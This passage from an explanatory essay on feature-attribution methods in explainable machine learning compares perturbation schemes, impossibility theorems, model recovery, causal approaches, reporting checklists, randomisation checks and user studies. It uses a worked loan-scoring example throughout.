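The three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects and did not predict the direction of the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods is no evidence that they have found the causes of a model's behaviour. This is reasonable, since methods that make similar comparisons can agree and still miss the effect of a different change.

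The correlations could be low even if the attributions describe the probe correctly, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions change the language model, which may use the same features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to know what matters in the language model. The perturbations also differ, since the attributions compare each feature with average values while the intervention adds a fixed amount to it.

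In another test, they edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the features that had changed with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The baseline could also contribute, because deleting a word can return its features to zero. Most features are usually inactive, so zero is often close to their average, and a comparison with the average then gives them little credit.

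## Can a choice of perturbation be justified?

Suppose the lender's formula includes the rule that deducts 50 points when income is below 30 and debts are above 15. An applicant with an income of 28 and debts of 20 (in thousands of dollars) scores 426, and the lender turns her down. She wants to know how she could raise her score over the next year. She also wants to know why she scored below the average successful applicant, who has an income of 60, debts of 10 and a score of 580.

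| Her question | Perturbation | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could I do to raise my score? | Earn 5 more, or pay off 5 of debt | +60 | +70 |
| Why am I below the average successful applicant? | Replace her values with 60 and 10, and compute Shapley values | −89 | −65 |

Debt comes first for one question and income for the other. In each case, the lender's reason for choosing the perturbation doesn't depend on which explanation the lender prefers.

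Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, defend this way of choosing. They describe an explanation as a statistic that reduces a complicated function to a few numbers, much as a mean reduces a list of incomes to one. Incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 260 have a mean of 80 and a median of 40. Statisticians don't run benchmarks to decide which is better, because they know what each describes. Bordt and colleagues think benchmarks can reveal how an explanation method behaves, but not what its output means.

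A statistic has an interpretation, in their sense, if it has a clear link to an intuitive concept. For example, a counterfactual explanation is the closest input that would get a different prediction, so it shows the user what would have to change. They argue that feature attributions lack an interpretation, because methods that are all supposed to measure importance give very different results and so can't all measure the same thing. This is a good argument against a single concept of importance, but it doesn't show that each method lacks an interpretation, and the +60 in the table has a clear one.

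Starting from the question still leaves some choices open. If the lender compares the applicant with successful applicants of her own age, whose average income is 45 and average debts are 8, the attributions become −59 for income and −73 for debt, and their order reverses, so she has to say whom she wants to be compared with. For her other question, the lender needs to know what she can afford. If she can pay off only 2 of her debts, her score rises by 8 instead of 70. These facts about her situation give the ranges meaning, as an engineer's uncertainty about a soil's permeability does.

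The Shapley value also splits the 50-point deduction equally between income and debt, though nothing about the applicant or her question requires this. The lender could instead report the deduction separately.

### When an attribution answers a different question

People often use attributions to answer questions that don't match the perturbation scheme. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a clinical-trial study that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. They prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

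Their theorem concerns a user who wants to know how a model responds when one feature moves by up to δ from its current value. The user chooses between two hypotheses, such as that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the attributions. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of choosing correctly under each hypothesis, for the model on which the user does worst.

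The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. There are two main assumptions:

- **The baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood.** At least some of the reference values must lie more than δ from the feature's current value.
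- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It must include models that behave as hypothesised inside the neighbourhood and follow any of a family of simple piecewise-linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

Under these assumptions, for any rule the user might follow,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent for each, so it already reaches this limit.

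Three single-feature models show why. The input is x = 2, the neighbourhood runs from 1.5 to 2.5, and the baseline is 0. A straight line connects each model's outputs at 0 and 1.5.

| Model | Output from 1.5 to 2.5 | Output at 0 | Attribution at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x − 1, which rises | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 − x, which falls | 0 | 1 |
| C | x − 1, which rises | 3 | −2 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(2) − f(0). Models A and B get the same attribution, although they respond to small changes in opposite ways. Models A and C respond identically to small changes, but their attributions have opposite signs. The general proof works the same way. Given any local behaviour and any number, we can construct a model with that behaviour near the input and that number as its attribution by adjusting the model elsewhere.

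A positive attribution from SHAP or Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that changing it would have no effect. This failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about, whereas the no free lunch theorem guarantees only that an explanation fits badly in some neighbourhood, which could be far away.

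The attributions in the table are still correct as comparisons with the baseline. The theorem limits what a user can infer about local behaviour from the attributions of a complete and linear method, but does not address whether two such methods must disagree. Sarpong and Commey summarise it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can combine linearity, completeness and a kind of faithfulness, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

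It is also a worst-case result, and real models might be easier to read than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore consider random models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1, the attribution and the slope have different signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time if xⁿ averages between ½ and 1 over the baseline. This claim seems to need a further condition, such as a baseline with an average of zero. A single baseline value of 0.87 meets the stated condition when n = 2, but the signs then differ only about 1 per cent of the time, because the baseline is so close to the input.

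Their experiments are better evidence about ordinary models. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 predictions per network. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded whether increasing it raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output varied more than usual. A simple threshold on the attributions from SHAP or Integrated Gradients predicted these results little better than chance in almost every case.

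The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that uses Gaussian noise did much better on some of the tabular datasets. These methods return slopes, which suit questions about small changes. But on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to chance. So choosing a method that suits the question helps, but does not guarantee a useful answer.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to try the changes the user cares about. Suppose the user wants to know whether a feature has any effect within a range of width δ. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and the largest effect is at least ε, then n random queries in that range detect it with probability

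1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92 per cent. In the experiments on tabular data, SHAP averaged over 100 reference records and 500 subsets of features, which can mean 50,000 runs for one prediction. But the direct approach needs many more queries when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features.

### Recovering a linear model

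Han and colleagues propose a test, which they call model recovery, that doesn't depend on the user's question. If the explained model is simple enough to serve as a surrogate, the explanation should reproduce it. For a linear model, the attributions should equal the model's weights under at least one distribution of the type of noise the method uses.

For the lender's original formula (without the 50-point rule), the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, so they pass. The other five methods in the framework fail because they return the weights multiplied by the applicant's values.

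Han and colleagues checked this in their second experiment by explaining 100 predictions of a linear regression trained on the life-expectancy data. Attributions from SmoothGrad and the plain gradient matched the regression's weights, and those from the five failing methods matched the weights multiplied by the inputs. A logistic regression on the home-equity data gave similar results. These results follow from the algebra, so any correct implementation would produce them.

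They recommend choosing a method that passes for the type of data being analyzed. For continuous features, these are methods that add noise, or versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input that omit the final multiplication by the input. For binary features, they are methods that use masks. None of the eight methods suits features with several separate values, such as an applicant's number of children, so analysts would have to design a new one.

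The test excludes some methods, but it can't determine how wide the neighbourhood should be. SmoothGrad recovers a linear model at any noise level, so it always passes, even though its answer for a function such as min(x, 1) depends on the noise level. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the user to choose the neighbourhood that best suits the context.

The test also assumes that a good explanation of a linear model consists of its weights. The five methods that fail it return contributions instead, and someone who wants to know where a score came from may prefer those.

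### Appealing to cause and effect

Answering even a well-chosen question can require knowledge that isn't in the model. Suppose the applicant can earn 5 more only by taking a job that requires a car, and buying the car would add 4 to her debts. Her score would then rise by 44, not 60. The lender's formula can't show that one change brings about the other.

Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that disputes about explanations persist because researchers neglect causal knowledge. In his view, a correct explanation exists, and a causal model of the relevant system determines it. A structural causal model consists of variables, equations that say how each variable depends on its causes, and a probability distribution for outside influences. An analyst can use the model to work out what would happen if a variable were changed.

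Karimi divides explanations into six questions, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions. He proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six under standard assumptions, including that it has no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes. He also proves that using any other causal model leads to at least one wrong answer.

The second result follows almost directly from its premises. The proof defines a correct answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi defends this as an ideal to aim for, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers approximate but seldom have. The ideal is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a user with one question needs the whole causal model. Someone who wants to know only how the lender's program responds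 to a number typed into the income field can find out by running it.

Causal knowledge is also hard to obtain. Karimi writes that the number of samples needed to discover causal relationships grows exponentially with the number of variables, and that hidden common causes can make the results wrong. Even with unlimited data, several causal models may fit equally well. In the pay example, the four records would look the same whether age determined experience or experience determined age. We can choose between those two by common sense, but we couldn't do that for most relationships among hundreds of medical measurements.

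Karimi therefore recommends partial causal models based on knowledge of the field, with sensitivity analysis to show how much the explanations change when the causal assumptions change slightly. He accepts that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases.

A causal model is a good way to determine what else changes when a feature changes, but it doesn't determine how large the first change should be or what to compare the result with. The applicant still has to decide whether she wants to know the effect of earning 5 more or of having the income of an average successful applicant.

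### Disclosing the scheme

If no general rule determines which perturbation to use, researchers can at least report the one they used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist in three parts.

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and output; what counts as a feature and how the display treats the scores; the baseline |
| The method | The meaning of absence or the perturbation distribution; the path or sampling design; the axioms the method satisfies; the approximation error and random seeds |
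| The evidence | A randomisation check; scores for faithfulness and stability; known weaknesses that apply |

They also suggest an order for investigating why two methods disagree. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and definitions of absence, and then estimates the sampling error. Only a disagreement that remains after these steps is substantive. The first or second step would have resolved many of the conflicts between slopes and contributions.

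One of their worked examples, a credit-risk model made of decision trees, shows what disclosure can and can't achieve. TreeSHAP explains the model by comparison with 1,000 reference records, and the report gives an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. But infidelity under small amounts of noise favours explanations that give the model's local slopes, and TreeSHAP gives contributions relative to the reference records. Small changes to the input also often leave a decision tree's output unchanged, so an explanation of all zeros might have scored just as well.

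A reader can notice this mismatch only because the report states both schemes, which is a good argument for the checklist. The mismatch also shows that a study can complete every item and still use an unsuitable test. The first part of the checklist covers the model, the features and the baseline, but not what the user wants to know.

Reporting a setting doesn't explain what it means, either. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that LIME requires users to choose a neighbourhood but doesn't make clear which aspect of the explanation that choice is supposed to control. They surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 9 said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters. If a report gave LIME's kernel width as 0.25, these users could reproduce the explanation but wouldn't know whether 0.25 was sensible.

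### Planting the answer

Another way to avoid scoring explanations on perturbed inputs is to use a model whose workings are already known. The analyst can then check whether the attributions identify the features the model uses. Two examples are the planted instructions in the test of ContextCite and the transformer that researchers compiled from a program.

If researchers plant a rule in the data and train a model on it, the model may learn something else. AttributionLab, a test environment from 2023, avoids this by setting the network's weights by hand. An attribution method that fails on a network this simple is hard to trust on a larger one, although success on the simple network doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

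It can be hard to say which answer is correct, even with a known model. Suppose a lender records each applicant's total income, which is a regular salary plus a one-off bonus, and records the bonus separately. Only the salary affects repayment, and the bonus is unrelated to the salary. The best model subtracts the bonus from the total income, so it uses the bonus, even though the bonus alone doesn't help predict repayment.

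Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In 2024 Stefan Haufe and colleagues criticised popular attribution methods for giving importance to features that are unrelated to the outcome. Highlighting these features is a serious error if a doctor takes them for signs of disease, but not if an engineer wants to know which inputs a program reads. Anyone designing a test with a planted answer therefore has to specify whether the attribution should describe the model or the data, as an analyst does when choosing between marginal and conditional replacement.

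Models whose workings are known are most useful for checking whether an attribution method distinguishes the features a model uses from those it ignores. They are less useful for checking how much the method attributes to each feature, because that amount still depends on the replacement value, as it did for x₁ × x₂.

### Randomising the weights

A randomisation check changes the model instead of the input. The analyst computes an attribution, replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and computes the attribution again. If the two are nearly the same, the attribution can't reflect what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced the check in 2018. Guided backpropagation, a well-known method, fails it. An edge detector would fail too, because it doesn't use the network.

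Passing the check is much weaker evidence. Integrated Gradients depends on the weights whether its baseline is black or white, so the check gives no reason to prefer one baseline to the other. A map of random noise, redrawn each time, would also look completely different after the weights changed, so it would pass without containing any information about the network.

The check also needs a measure of similarity, which can favour some methods over others. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular. If an analyst replaces the weights of the lender's original formula, 2 and −4, with random weights of 4 and 2, the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0. For the applicant at (50, 10), gradient times input changes from (100, −40) to (200, 20), a similarity of 0.89. Gradient times input looks insensitive to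 the weights only because both attributions multiply a weight by the same large income. In one of Sarpong and Commey's worked examples, a method passes with a similarity below 0.1, and gradient times input would fail by that standard.

So the check can rule out an attribution method that ignores the model, but even that requires a suitable measure of similarity. It gives no basis for choosing between perturbation schemes.

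### Testing an explanation on a task

The lender could also test explanations by seeing how applicants use them. It might show the applicant one of the two attributions, ask whether she would rather earn 5 more or pay off 5 of her debt, and run the model on her choice. If she saw the attribution based on the average successful applicant, she would probably choose to earn more, because income has the larger attribution. That would raise her score by 60, but paying off debt would have raised it by 70.

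This test still changes the model's inputs, but the applicant's decision determines which changes to try. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues worked the same way, with a simple rule in place of a person.

Machine-learning researchers rarely run such tests with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this classification, 77 per cent proposed new methods and 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent included a user study and only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These figures are approximate, because the researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

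Of the 34 practitioners in their survey, 15 didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Eighteen chose a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, compared with ten who cited rigorous research. Even so, 26 found explanations at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more willing to answer. Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for testing the explanations, because people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

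Testing an explanation on a task measures the person and the presentation as well as the explanation, so a poor result could come from a confusing chart. A faithful explanation can also fail to help anyone. In an example from Moshkovitz and colleagues, a saliency map correctly highlights a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, but doesn't help with the diagnosis or the next step.

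User studies are slow and expensive, so Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest using automated scores for routine work after checking that the scores predict how well people perform a particular task. A lender could compute fidelity on pay rises and debt repayments of realistic sizes, then test whether explanations with higher fidelity lead applicants to better choices. If they did, that would be evidence that the score was useful for this purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose this as a direction for research and don't validate a score this way themselves.
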